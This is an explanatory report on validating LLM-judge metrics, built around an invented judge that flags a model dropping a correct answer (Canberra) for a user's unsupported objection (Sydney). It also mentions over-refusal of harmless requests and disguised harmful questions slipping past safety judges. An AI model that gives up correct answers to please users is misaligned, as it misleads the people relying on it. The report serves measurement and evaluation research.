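# Accuracy, Specificity and Selectivity in Validating AI Evaluation Metrics

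## What accuracy, specificity and selectivity mean

People who evaluate language models cannot read every reply, so they rely mostly on a metric, a procedure that turns a model's outputs into a label or a score. Often the metric is itself a language model, called a judge. Evaluators use judges to estimate how often a model flatters its users, refuses harmless requests or gives dangerous advice. Validating a judge means gathering evidence that, for example, it is counting flattery and not apologies or long replies. Evaluators usually describe the results in terms of accuracy, specificity and selectivity, but chemists, physicians, machine-learning researchers and metrologists (who study measurement itself) define these words differently.

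The example throughout is an invented judge that flags sycophantic replies, in which a model abandons a correct answer to please the user. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers Canberra. The user replies that it is surely Sydney. The model apologises, tells the user they are right, and changes its answer to Sydney. The judge reads the whole exchange and either flags it or doesn't, and in this case it should flag it.

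With the cities swapped, the model first answers Sydney, the user objects that it is Canberra, and the model apologises, tells the user they are right, and changes its answer to Canberra. The model had good reason to change its mind because the user was right, yet its final reply can match the sycophantic one word for word, apart from the city's name. A look-alike is a case like this one, which lacks the behaviour in question but shares surface features with cases that have it. A warranted change of mind is the obvious look-alike for a sycophancy judge, which can tell the two exchanges apart only if its label depends on which city is the capital.

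The target of a metric, which psychologists call the construct, is the behaviour or property that its makers want it to measure. To check whether the judge measures its target, evaluators need a reference label for each case, which is a label they are prepared to treat as correct. Reference labels usually come from trained human raters, who make mistakes. Metrologists have the same difficulty with physical quantities. Their standard vocabulary (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology [JCGM], 2012) treats the true value of a quantity as unknowable in practice, but it also defines a "conventional value", which people attribute to a quantity by agreement for a given purpose. A reference label is best thought of as a conventional value, so calling the judge "right" means that it agrees with the raters.

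Each case now has two labels, which gives four possibilities. Statisticians lay them out in a confusion table:

| | Raters: sycophantic | Raters: not sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags** | True positive: the model gave up Canberra for Sydney, and the judge caught it | False positive: the model rightly moved to Canberra, and the judge flagged it anyway |
| **Judge does not flag** | False negative: the model gave up Canberra for Sydney, and the judge missed it | True negative: the model rightly moved to Canberra, or never moved at all, and the judge let it pass |

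In this report, accuracy is how closely a metric's outputs agree with the reference labels or accepted values. For a judge with two labels, the simplest measure of accuracy is the share of all cases it labels correctly (true positives and true negatives). Specificity is the share of cases without the target that the metric leaves unflagged (true negatives divided by the sum of true negatives and false positives). Sensitivity is the share of cases with the target that the metric flags (true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives).

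Selectivity is the degree to which the metric's output depends on the target and not on other features of the case, such as an apology, the length of the reply or how sure the user sounds. An evaluator can calculate accuracy and specificity from the four counts in the table, but assessing selectivity requires further evidence because the counts do not show why the judge flagged the cases it did.

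### Why "accuracy" causes confusion

Most people in machine learning use "accuracy" to mean the share of correct labels, which is a number. In metrology, JCGM defines measurement accuracy as the closeness of agreement between a measured value and a true value, and adds that this closeness is not a quantity. Accuracy in this sense can only be used to compare measurements, and the one with the smaller error is more accurate.

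The vocabulary then distinguishes trueness from precision, which everyday talk about accuracy conflates. Trueness is how close the average of endlessly repeated measurements would come to a reference value. Precision is how close the repeated results are to one another. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high every morning has excellent precision but poor trueness. Its error is systematic, meaning that it stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. A scale whose readings scatter around the right weight has good trueness but poor precision, because its error is random.

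The distinction carries over to judges fairly well. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so an evaluator can run the judge on a single exchange many times. If the label changes from run to run, precision is poor, and taking the majority label over several runs will make the result more stable. But if the judge flags the warranted move to Canberra on every run, the error is systematic and more runs won't help. The consistency may also make the judge look more trustworthy than it is.

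The formal definitions carry over less well to AI evaluation. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), whose title uses accuracy as the umbrella term, covers only methods that give results on a continuous scale, so it does not apply to yes-or-no labels. "Precision" also has a different meaning in information retrieval and machine learning, where it is the share of flagged cases that really have the target, rather than the agreement between repeated measurements.

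Measurement specialists have not agreed on the wording either. Drug regulators follow a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which aligns their rules across countries. The American edition, FDA's *Q2(R2) Validation of Analytical Procedures* (2024), defines accuracy as the closeness between an accepted reference value and the value or values measured. The European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received* (2022) records that two commenters on the draft, Andrea Gaggioli of Italy's ISS and the company Guerbet, asked ICH to call this "trueness" and to keep "accuracy" for trueness and precision combined. The final text kept "accuracy". A 2021 draft of the next metrology vocabulary from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) changes the whole group of terms that includes accuracy, trueness and error.

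The ICH wording is the most convenient of these for an evaluator checking a judge, because it defines accuracy as agreement with an accepted value, and the true value need not be known. It also covers procedures that compute a result from many variables at once. When these procedures sort samples into classes, FDA accepts the misclassification rate as a way to characterise accuracy, so the term means much the same thing in chemistry as in machine learning.

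In AI evaluation, "accuracy" has one more sense, which the laboratory sciences lack. In reports on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, a model's accuracy means the share of questions it answers correctly. In the sycophancy example, that would be how often the model ends up saying Canberra, whereas the judge's accuracy is how often it labels an exchange as the raters did. A sentence such as "accuracy fell when users objected" could therefore mean that the model gave in more often or that the judge got worse at labelling, and a reader could not tell which. It is simplest to call the model's result a score and reserve "accuracy" for the metric.

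### Why "specificity" and "selectivity" cause more

*Lateral Flow Assays for Pathogen Detection*, a paper on strip tests like those in home COVID kits, defines clinical specificity as the proportion of people without the disease who test negative. Researchers calculate it by comparing the test's results with those of an established reference standard in a two-by-two table. The definition given above is the same, except that it refers to cases without the target instead of people without the disease.

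Laboratories also use the term analytical specificity, which means how well a test detects only its target substance. It concerns substances rather than patients, so a positive result can be analytically correct but clinically false. *Considerations regarding Interpretation of Positive SARS-CoV-2 Molecular Results with Late Cycle Threshold Values* describes an example. A PCR test copies viral genetic material in cycles until there is enough to detect, so a positive result that appears only after many cycles points to a very small amount in the sample. People sometimes call such a result a false positive. It may well be one clinically, because finding the material did not correctly identify disease, but it very probably isn't one analytically, because the test detected viral material that was in the sample.

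The sycophancy judge can fail in this way. It might flag the switch to Canberra because the model changed its answer and apologised. The judge would have correctly detected an apologetic change of answer, but the case is not sycophancy. An evaluator who checks only whether the judge detected something real will miss the error.

Some glossaries combine these senses. *Validation of high throughput sequencing and microbial forensics applications* defines "analytical specificity" with the formula for the true-negative rate. It describes accuracy as similarity to the true value, then calculates it as the share of correct results. Both calculations are valid, but a reader who knows only one of the traditions will misunderstand what the laboratory tested.

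Analytical chemists object to expressing specificity as a percentage. *Selectivity in analytical chemistry* (Vessman, Stefan and colleagues, 2001) sets out the recommendation of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC). Chemists had been using "specificity" and "selectivity" interchangeably for a method's ability to distinguish the analyte, the substance of interest, from everything else in the sample. The paper treats specificity as absolute. It cites a textbook in which a specific reaction occurs only with the analyte, while a selective one can occur with other substances but shows a degree of preference for the analyte. A method is therefore either specific or not, and "few, if any, methods are specific". A 1983 IUPAC paper had already described specificity as the ultimate of selectivity, the end point of a scale.

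The recommended word is selectivity, which comes in degrees. Vessman and colleagues define it as the extent to which a method can determine particular analytes in a mixture "without interferences from other components of similar behavior". The similarity of those other components matters a good deal for AI metrics. Showing that a glucose test ignores other sugars is more informative than showing that it ignores table salt, because other sugars are easier to mistake for glucose.

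Chemists have been better at improving selectivity than at quantifying it. Modern methods usually combine several selective steps in sequence, so that each reduces the interference left by the one before. For instance, a chromatograph separates the components of a sample, which then go through one or more rounds of mass spectrometry. Betteridge proposed a selectivity index, but other chemists discussed its defects, and the 1983 paper reached no clear conclusion about its usefulness. Vessman and colleagues list practical ways of calculating selectivity among the problems still to be solved, so AI evaluators can't take an agreed formula from chemistry.

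Selectivity is still the preferred term. The IUPAC Gold Book, a compendium of terms, has a current entry for *analytical selectivity* (2025). The contents list of JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations*, the online metrology vocabulary, includes the selectivity of a measuring system but not specificity.

Drug regulators kept both words. The glossary in the FDA edition of the guideline has a single entry, "Specificity/Selectivity", which defines both terms as describing how far other substances interfere with the determination of an analyte. Specificity typically means the ultimate state, in which a procedure measures the desired analyte unequivocally, while selectivity is a matter of degree. A procedure that is not specific can therefore still pass if its developers show that it is selective enough for the purpose. Where one procedure does not discriminate well enough, the guideline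 recommends combining two or more.

The same guideline covers identity tests, which check only whether a sample is the substance it is supposed to be. Of the procedures in the guideline, these are the most similar to a judge that assigns one of two labels. Developers must show that the test gives positive results on samples that contain the analyte and negative results on samples that do not. They should also confirm that it gives no positive results on materials structurally similar or closely related to the analyte. FDA lists this specificity testing as normal for identity procedures and a separate accuracy test as not normally needed.

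AI research has added its own meanings for "selectivity" and "specificity". *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal states. It defines a probe's "selectivity" as its accuracy on a real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats this definition. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) uses "specificity" for a semi-partial correlation, here the correlation between a creativity test and the part of a benchmark score that general capability does not predict.

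| Field | Word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Metrology | accuracy | closeness of a measured value to a true value |
| Metrology | trueness | closeness of the average of endlessly repeated results to a reference value |
| Metrology | precision | closeness of repeated results to one another |
| Machine learning | accuracy | share of correct labels; also the benchmark score of a model under test |
| Medicine | specificity | share of people without the disease who test negative |
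| Analytical chemistry (IUPAC) | specificity | complete freedom from interference, which a method has or lacks |
| Analytical chemistry (IUPAC) | selectivity | extent to which a method picks out the analyte among similar components |
| Drug regulation (ICH) | specificity/selectivity | the chemists' two senses, in one entry |
| Research on probes | selectivity | accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a control task |
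| Creativity tests (Schapiro and colleagues) | specificity | correlation with the part of an outcome that general capability does not predict |

### The usage adopted here

This report uses "specificity" in its medical sense, the true-negative rate, and "selectivity" in its chemical sense. A judge that either flags an item or doesn't has the same form as a diagnostic test, and the statistical methods for correcting such a test's errors are written in terms of sensitivity and specificity. A chemist could fairly object that this usage invites people to report specificity as a percentage, which IUPAC wanted to abolish. Writing "true-negative rate" every time would avoid the conflict, but evaluators would still need the medical sense of "specificity" to use those methods.

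Evaluators need the term "selectivity" to describe how far a metric depends on the wrong features, which no error rate measures. Metrologists have a similar term, "influence quantity", for something that doesn't change the quantity being measured but does change how the instrument's reading relates to it. One of the examples in JCGM is bilirubin, a yellow pigment, when a laboratory measures haemoglobin in blood plasma. An apology is an influence quantity for the sycophancy judge. "Selectivity", which comes from chemistry, suits the purpose better because it describes the method rather than the interfering factor, and because it comes in degrees. Hardly any judge will be completely unaffected by tone and length, so the useful question is how much they affect it. Some statistical tables also use "selectivity" for the true-negative rate, but that use is worth avoiding because the rate already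 has a name and evaluators would be left without a term for dependence on the wrong features.

Sensitivity also has several meanings. In metrology, it is the change in an instrument's reading divided by the change in the quantity being measured, and laboratories use "analytical sensitivity" for the smallest amount that a test can detect. *Lateral Flow Assays for Pathogen Detection* points out that a better detection limit does not necessarily make a test catch more patients, partly because real blood and swab samples contain substances that interfere. For AI metrics, this report always uses sensitivity to mean the share of cases with the target that the metric flags.

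### How a metric can have one property and lack another

A judge can be accurate without being specific. If nearly every reply in a sample is sycophantic, a judge that flags every reply will almost always agree with the raters, but its specificity is zero because it also flags all the replies that aren't sycophantic. If sycophancy is rare in the sample, a judge that flags nothing is accurate and perfectly specific, but it misses every sycophantic reply.

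Accuracy and specificity can both be high while selectivity is poor. For example, a judge meant to detect sycophancy might in effect flag apologies. If the models in a sample apologise when they give up a correct answer and hardly ever otherwise, the judge's labels will closely match the raters', and it will flag few non-sycophantic responses. But if a developer then trains a model to apologise less, the reported rate of sycophancy will drop even if the model abandons correct answers as often as before.

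Adding look-alikes to the sample would expose that judge, but not every unselective one. Another judge might flag an exchange only when the model has both moved to a wrong answer and apologised. It never flags a warranted change of mind, so its specificity is perfect even on the hardest look-alikes. But it misses every case in which the model gives in without apologising, so its dependence on apologies lowers its sensitivity.

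A judge can also be selective but have poor accuracy and specificity. Suppose a judge scores how far the model retreated from a correct answer, is unaffected by tone or length, and flags every exchange whose score passes a cut-off. If the cut-off is too low, the judge will flag a model that merely hedges ("Canberra, although I can see why you would think of Sydney"), when the raters wanted to flag only models that abandoned the correct answer. These false positives lower its specificity and its agreement with the raters, even though its score depends only on the retreat. Raising the cut-off can fix this, but it would not fix the judge that counts apologies.

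## Defining what the metric is meant to measure

The hedging reply ("Canberra, although I can see why you would think of Sydney") is a false positive only because the raters decided that hedging isn't sycophancy. If they had decided that any softening under pressure is sycophantic, the same flag would be a true positive, and the judge's accuracy and specificity would be higher without any change to the judge. Selectivity also depends on that decision, because an evaluator can't tell whether the judge responds to features outside the target without first deciding which features belong to it.

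*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of two people who use the word "aggressiveness" differently. The first uses it to mean overt assault on others, while the second also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that a test picks up repressed hostility would convince the second person that the test works and the first that it doesn't. The paper therefore requires anyone who proposes a test to state the underlying theory clearly enough for others to accept or reject it. A user who rejects the theory has to validate the test again.

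People use "sycophancy" just as loosely, to mean abandoning correct answers, praising weak work or echoing a user's politics. A judge could be good at detecting one of these and useless for the others.

### Writing the definition

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level framework from the social sciences. The background concept is everything people associate with a word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which connects the word to things people can observe. The measurement instruments are the procedures that apply the definition, such as guidelines for raters or a prompt for a judge, and the measurements are the labels and rates they produce.

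They argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, gave only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to rely on their own understanding. They could reasonably differ over whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. A written definition also lets more people take part in the discussion. Few outsiders can criticise a judge's prompt, but a disabled person can read a definition of demeaning text and object that it leaves out calling people like them "inspirational".

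So far, the sycophancy judge has been meant to detect a model abandoning a correct answer to please the user. Raters can't apply that wording because a transcript doesn't show a motive. The definition below instead uses whether the user gave the model any reason to change its answer, which raters can check.

| Part of the definition | Wording |
|---|---|
| What counts | The model's answer before the objection is correct. The user disagrees, insists, sounds annoyed or claims expertise, but offers no evidence or argument. In its next reply the model no longer gives the correct answer as its own. It need not apologise or name the wrong answer. |
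| What does not count | The model keeps the correct answer, in whatever tone. The model moves away from a wrong answer. The model changes its answer after the user offers evidence or an argument, even a bad one. |
| Unit judged | One exchange: the question, the answer, the objection and the reply to that objection. A further objection starts a new exchange. |
| Source of the facts | An answer key that the evaluator has checked, for questions with one settled answer. |
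| Outside the scope | Praise of weak work, agreement with opinions, and flattery that changes no answer. |

The look-alikes need a list of their own:

| Look-alike | Shared with sycophancy | Why it is not sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| The model moves from Sydney to Canberra when the user objects | Apology, agreement, changed answer | The user was right |
| "Canberra, although I can see why you would think of Sydney" | Softer tone, sympathy for the user's view | The answer is still Canberra |
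| "I'm sorry for the confusion, but it is Canberra" | Apology | The answer is still Canberra |
| The user explains that they meant the largest city, and the model says Sydney | Agreement, changed answer | The question changed |
| The user asks the model to pretend, for a story, that Sydney is the capital | The model states a falsehood on request | The model gives no factual answer |
| The user pastes a forged government page that names Sydney, and the model accepts it | A correct answer abandoned for a wrong one | The user offered evidence, though false |
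| The model says Melbourne, the user says Sydney, and the model agrees | Agreement with a wrong claim | The model had no correct answer to abandon |

Some of these decisions are debatable. An evaluator worried about manipulation may well want to count the forged page, and the Melbourne case looks like sycophancy in the everyday sense. Excluding both limits the metric to one behaviour that raters can identify reliably, but the evaluator should then report a rate of "abandoning correct answers without being given a reason" rather than "sycophancy" in general.

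The reported rate of sycophancy depends on the unit being counted. Suppose a model says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, defends that answer against two objections, and gives in at the third. The rate is one in three if the evaluator counts exchanges, but 100% if the evaluator counts the whole conversation as one unit. Whether the model itself should be called sycophantic also depends on how the evaluator chose the exchanges and how high a rate is enough to justify the label.

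Wallach and colleagues recommend giving raters examples and counterexamples, then running pilot studies to find ambiguities. The list of look-alikes provides the counterexamples, and the evaluator can also use it to decide which cases to collect for measuring specificity.

### Construct validity and its two failures

Before 1950, according to the history *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, validity was a statistical index. Researchers judged a test by how well its scores predicted a criterion, an outside measure that was taken to represent the true amount of the attribute. This approach works when people accept the criterion, as when an employer wants to predict output on an assembly line and can count it.

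Cronbach and Meehl wrote about attributes, such as anxiety, for which no adequate criterion exists. In their example, psychiatrists rate patients for "compulsive rigidity" so that researchers can check a test in which patients count dots. A psychiatrist rates one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so researchers have no reason to assume the rating is correct and judge the test against it. Human labels for sycophancy may likewise be no more accurate than the metric they are used to check.

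Cronbach and Meehl propose replacing a single criterion with a nomological network, a set of stated relations that connect the construct to other constructs and to observable events. For sycophancy, one such relation might be that a model instructed to agree with its users abandons correct answers more often than the same model instructed to point out their mistakes. Each successful prediction from the network gives some support to reading the score as a measure of the construct. A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the test, the theory or the experiment could be at fault. Researchers may respond by redefining the construct, but they then have to test the new version on fresh data. Likewise, an evaluator who redefines sycophancy after looking at the judge's mistakes needs new cases to test the definition.

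The definition also determines what a correlation means. Cronbach and Meehl suppose that a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) is unrelated to creativity. If the definition included knowledge, the same correlation would not count against the test.

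Forty years later, *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) brought the older kinds of validity together under construct validity. Messick held that validity is a property of how people interpret a score and act on it, not of the test itself. The evidence can concern the test's content, the processes behind the responses, the scoring rule, generalisation to other settings, relations with other measures, or social consequences. Some theorists disagree, holding that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure causes the scores.

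Messick's account of how measurement fails is the part of his work most useful for checking a judge. In construct underrepresentation, the assessment leaves out important parts of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, something outside the construct affects the scores. For instance, a history exam written in difficult prose gives poor readers marks that understate their knowledge of history.

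A judge underrepresents sycophancy if it recognises only replies that name the wrong city. It will miss "You're right, my mistake", which abandons the correct answer, Canberra, without mentioning Sydney. These misses lower the judge's sensitivity and therefore its accuracy. Its specificity can still be perfect, because missing sycophantic replies doesn't make it flag replies that aren't sycophantic. Its selectivity can also be unaffected, as long as it responds only to sycophancy.

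Construct-irrelevant variance is another name for poor selectivity. A judge that relies on apologies can lose specificity, sensitivity or neither, depending on the sample, and its accuracy changes accordingly. Messick thinks that every assessment suffers to some degree from both construct-irrelevant variance and construct underrepresentation. One fault can produce both, as in the judge described earlier, which flags a capitulation only if the model also apologises.

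These effects are visible only when the judge is at fault. If the written definition is too narrow, raters who follow it will miss the same cases as the judge, and the judge will look excellent. Wallach and colleagues distinguish conceptual debates, about whether the definition captures what people care about, from operational ones, about whether the instrument follows the definition. Comparing a judge with its raters can settle only operational questions.

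### How often benchmark developers define their targets

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examined how developers of language-model benchmarks handle these problems. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, going back to 2018 for three and 2020 for the rest. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and the language model GPT-4o mini reduced them to 522. In an earlier check on 50 articles, the model had kept eight of the nine that a person would have included. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining articles, kept 445, and answered a fixed set of questions about each one's target, tasks, scoring and claims.

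According to the reviewers, 78.2% of the articles defined what they meant to measure. About half of the targets had contested definitions. The main text gives the share as 47.8% of the definitions provided, but the appendix lists 225 targets with contested definitions and 203 with widely agreed ones, which would be slightly more than half. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured its target.

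The figure for definitions is less reliable than it looks. Pairs of reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles and agreed only 53.7% of the time on whether an article had defined its target, apparently because they differed on what counts as a definition. Their agreement scored 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average over all 30 questions was a moderate 0.52, so the review as a whole is more reliable than this one item. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it ends in 2024.

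Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon.
2. Measure it and nothing else.
3. Choose representative test items.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for the possibility that models have seen the test items in training.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Argue explicitly for the benchmark's validity.

They wrote these recommendations for benchmarks, but most apply to a judge with little change. Under the first, they suggest saying what the target is not when no agreed definition exists (for example, that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning), and naming the aspects left out. They also advise checking whether errors correlate with features outside the target. For the sycophancy judge, that means sorting its mistakes by the response's length and tone, and by whether it apologises.

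### Fitting the evidence to the claim

A definition makes a claim testable, but different claims need different amounts of evidence. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to write down the claim first and then decide whether it concerns a criterion, which people can measure directly, or a construct, which they can't.

Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To claim that a model answers such questions accurately, an evaluator must show that the benchmark covers the relevant topics and that the result holds in other settings where the claim is meant to apply. A claim that the model would pass a doctoral qualifying exam requires evidence that GPQA scores predict exam scores. A claim about general reasoning requires all of this and more, including agreement with other measures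 of reasoning and some way to rule out memorisation.

An evaluator could make a similar range of claims from the sycophancy judge's labels. The claim that a model abandoned correct answers in a certain share of these exchanges, without being given a reason, is close to what the judge labels. The claim that the model will tell users their bad business plans are good concerns a different behaviour, and the evaluator would have to show that one predicts the other. The claim that the model is sycophantic refers to a general disposition, for which nobody has worked out the network of relations that Cronbach and Meehl described. Salaudeen and colleagues say that such networks are missing for AI constructs generally.

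They also disagree with Messick about the scope of construct validity. Following the education researchers Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, they do not treat every kind of validity as part of it, since a test that reliably predicts an outcome can be useful even if nobody knows what it measures. This argument is reasonable when conditions are stable, but it is weaker for AI metrics because developers retrain models constantly, and retraining can break the link between the test and the outcome, as it would for the judge that counts apologies.

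Wallach and colleagues ask the evaluator to define the concept before building anything. Salaudeen and colleagues also let the evaluator start with an existing metric and look for claims it can support, which is more realistic for someone who has inherited an undocumented judge. The risk is that the evaluator will tailor the definition to whatever the judge flags, which is another reason to test the judge on fresh cases.

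### Choosing reference labels

Raters then have to apply the definition. For text that demeans social groups, Wallach and colleagues consider sociolinguists, who can identify linguistic patterns; members of the groups, who know how the text affects them; and crowdworkers, who cost less but may need more training. Raters for the sycophancy judge mainly need to know the right answer. A rater who believes that Sydney is the capital will label both of the original exchanges wrongly, so raters should have the answer key.

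Raters should also work independently and without seeing the judge's labels. *Tiny Moves* (2026) describes a check of this kind, in which two human experts received exactly the same prompt as the judge. The reference label recorded an error only if both experts flagged it. When they disagreed, the label was "no error", so a judge that flagged an error got a false positive. This rule tends to lower measured specificity and raise sensitivity, because only the clearest errors remain as positives. Recording an error when either expert flags it would have the opposite effect on both figures. An evaluator should choose the rule before seeing how the judge performs under each.

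Some researchers now use language models as raters too. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports a validation with four humans (the first author and three unpaid volunteers) and two AI raters, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. The paper sensibly gives the judge's agreement with each group as well as the pooled figure, since a pooled figure can hide the fact that a judge agrees with other language models but not with people. AI raters may share the judge's bias toward surface features, so their agreement is poor evidence of selectivity.

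The same paper compares raters' labels with the judges' final labels rather than with each intermediate decision, because most of those decisions could be correct but combined incorrectly. If the sycophancy judge checks the original answer, looks for evidence from the user, and then reads the reply, the raters' labels should be compared with its final flag, because the reported rate counts final flags.

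Raters will disagree, and the remedy depends on the cause. Sometimes they disagree because the definition is vague. If half the raters flag "You may be right, I'm not certain any more" and half don't, the evaluator should decide whether the model has still given Canberra as its answer, add the case to the guidelines, and have raters label new exchanges. If they then disagree less, the vague definition was probably the cause. Taking a majority vote without fixing the definition would hide the problem, and the judge would be scored against labels that are largely arbitrary in cases like this one.

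In other cases, people understand the definition and still disagree. Whether praise for a mediocre poem is excessive depends partly on what the reader thinks politeness requires. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) argues that many such items may not have a single correct label. In its experiments, the usual method of reducing ratings to one label and picking the judge that best agrees with it sometimes selected judges that performed as much as 34% worse than those chosen by alternative methods. Bean and colleagues likewise advise keeping the distribution of subjective ratings, describing the raters, and looking for meaningful differences between groups. A judge of excessive praise could then estimate what share of readers would object. This matters little for the capital-city judge, whose definition covers only questions with settled answers.

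### Targets made of several parts

A broader metric that covered capitulation, excessive praise and political echoing together may have no single property to detect, because "sycophancy" may be only a convenient name for several behaviours with no common source. If so, it makes no sense to ask whether the metric detects sycophancy, and better labels can't solve that problem.

The objection applies well beyond sycophancy, since 61.2% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues had composite targets. Messick saw that composite targets also make it less clear what counts as irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers had adopted a broader construct, "mathematical power", that includes both the skill and the knowledge.

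Wallach and colleagues require a definition to specify whether the concept causes its observable signs or consists of them. If a general disposition to please causes all three behaviours, models that show more of one should usually show more of the others, and a lack of correlation would count against the construct. If sycophancy consists of the three behaviours, they need not correlate. Similarly, a text that demeans a group by comparing its members to animals is no less demeaning if it does not also compare them to a disease.

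Even when a target merely consists of its parts, the evaluator has to defend the choice of parts, check the metric's accuracy, specificity and selectivity for each one, and justify the rule that combines them. The rule is partly a value judgement. If one model gives up correct answers more often and another praises bad work more often, the weights determine which is more sycophantic, and labelling more data can't show which weights are right. Bean and colleagues advise measuring the parts separately, though they accept that a combined score can be useful when no single measure is adequate. Publishing the separate scores next to the total lets readers apply their own weights.

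## Measuring accuracy and specificity against reference labels

Once raters have applied the definition to a sample, the evaluator runs the judge on the same sample and compares its labels with theirs. Suppose the sample contains 1,000 model replies to users' objections. The raters label 50 sycophantic and 950 not sycophantic. The judge flags 40 of the 50 sycophantic replies and 38 of the 950 others.

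| | Raters: sycophantic | Raters: not sycophantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags** | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| **Judge does not flag** | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with the raters on 40 + 912 = 952 of the 1,000 replies, so its accuracy is 95.2%. But a judge that never flags anything would have an accuracy of 95.0%, because it would agree with the raters on the 950 replies that aren't sycophantic. Accuracy therefore barely distinguishes the two judges, even though the second detects no sycophancy at all.

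*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes a real example of this kind of useless judge, which was meant to label whether models' descriptions were faithful. It called every response faithful, so it matched the authors' labels on 102 of 105 responses but missed all three inaccuracies.

The problem becomes visible when sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies are scored separately. The sycophancy judge flags 40 of the 50 sycophantic replies, a sensitivity of 80%, and correctly leaves 912 of the 950 others unflagged, a specificity of 96%. The judge that never flags has a sensitivity of zero.

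The judge flagged 78 replies and was right about 40 of them, so its precision, in the machine-learning sense, is 51%. Precision is the chance that a flagged reply is really sycophantic, which neither rate gives. It is this low despite the judge's 96% specificity because most replies are not sycophantic. The judge wrongly flagged 4% of the 950 non-sycophantic replies, or 38, almost as many as the 40 it correctly flagged among the 50 sycophantic ones.

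Balanced accuracy and Cohen's kappa are each meant to summarise the whole table. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 88% here and 50% for the judge that never flags. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If the judge had flagged 7.8% of replies at random, it would have agreed with the raters on 88.0% of them (0.078 × 0.05 + 0.922 × 0.95). The actual agreement is 7.2 points above that, out of a possible 12.0, so kappa is 0.60. Any judge that gives every reply the same label has a kappa of zero.

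### The effect of the base rate

The base rate in the sample is 5%. Some of these figures would change a great deal at a different base rate, even if the judge's error rates stayed the same. With a base rate of 0.5%, for instance, 10,000 replies would include 50 sycophantic ones. The judge would flag 40 of those and 398 of the other 9,950, so only about 9% of its flags would be right.

| Question | Figure | Base rate 0.5% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 50% |
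|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the judge agree with the raters? | Accuracy | 95.9% | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| What share of sycophantic replies does it flag? | Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| What share of other replies does it leave unflagged? | Specificity | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| What share of its flags are right? | Precision | 9% | 51% | 95% |
| How well does it do if both kinds of reply count equally? | Balanced accuracy | 88% | 88% | 88% |
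| How far does its agreement exceed chance? | Cohen's kappa | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Base rates this far apart can occur within one benchmark. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on Chinese-language safety questions, first in plain form and then rewritten to hide the harmful intent. Depending on the model, 0.9% to 3.4% of the responses to the plain questions were unsafe, compared with 12% to 30% for the rewritten ones. If a judge had 80% sensitivity and 96% specificity, about 16% of the responses it flagged would be unsafe at the lowest of those rates, and about 90% at the highest.

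The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the base rate changes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, because evaluators use the same judge and prompt on both datasets. The assumption is reasonable if only the mix of sycophantic and other replies changes, but it fails if the replies become harder to label. Yang and colleagues found that all seven safety judges they tested caught fewer unsafe responses when the question was hidden in an acrostic. Evaluators should therefore assume 80% sensitivity only for replies like those in the sample.

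### Choosing one figure to compare judges

An evaluator with several candidate judges may want a single number to rank them. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the measure in their title. They start from what the judge is for, which is usually to compare how often different models show a behaviour. If a model's true rate is x, the judge will report

reported rate = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x).

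The difference between two models' reported rates is therefore the difference between their true rates multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity called Youden's J. Ranking judges by J gives the same order as ranking them by balanced accuracy. For the sycophancy judge, J is 0.76. If one model gives in on 5% of occasions and another on 15%, the reported rates will be 7.8% and 15.4%, a gap of 7.6 points instead of 10.

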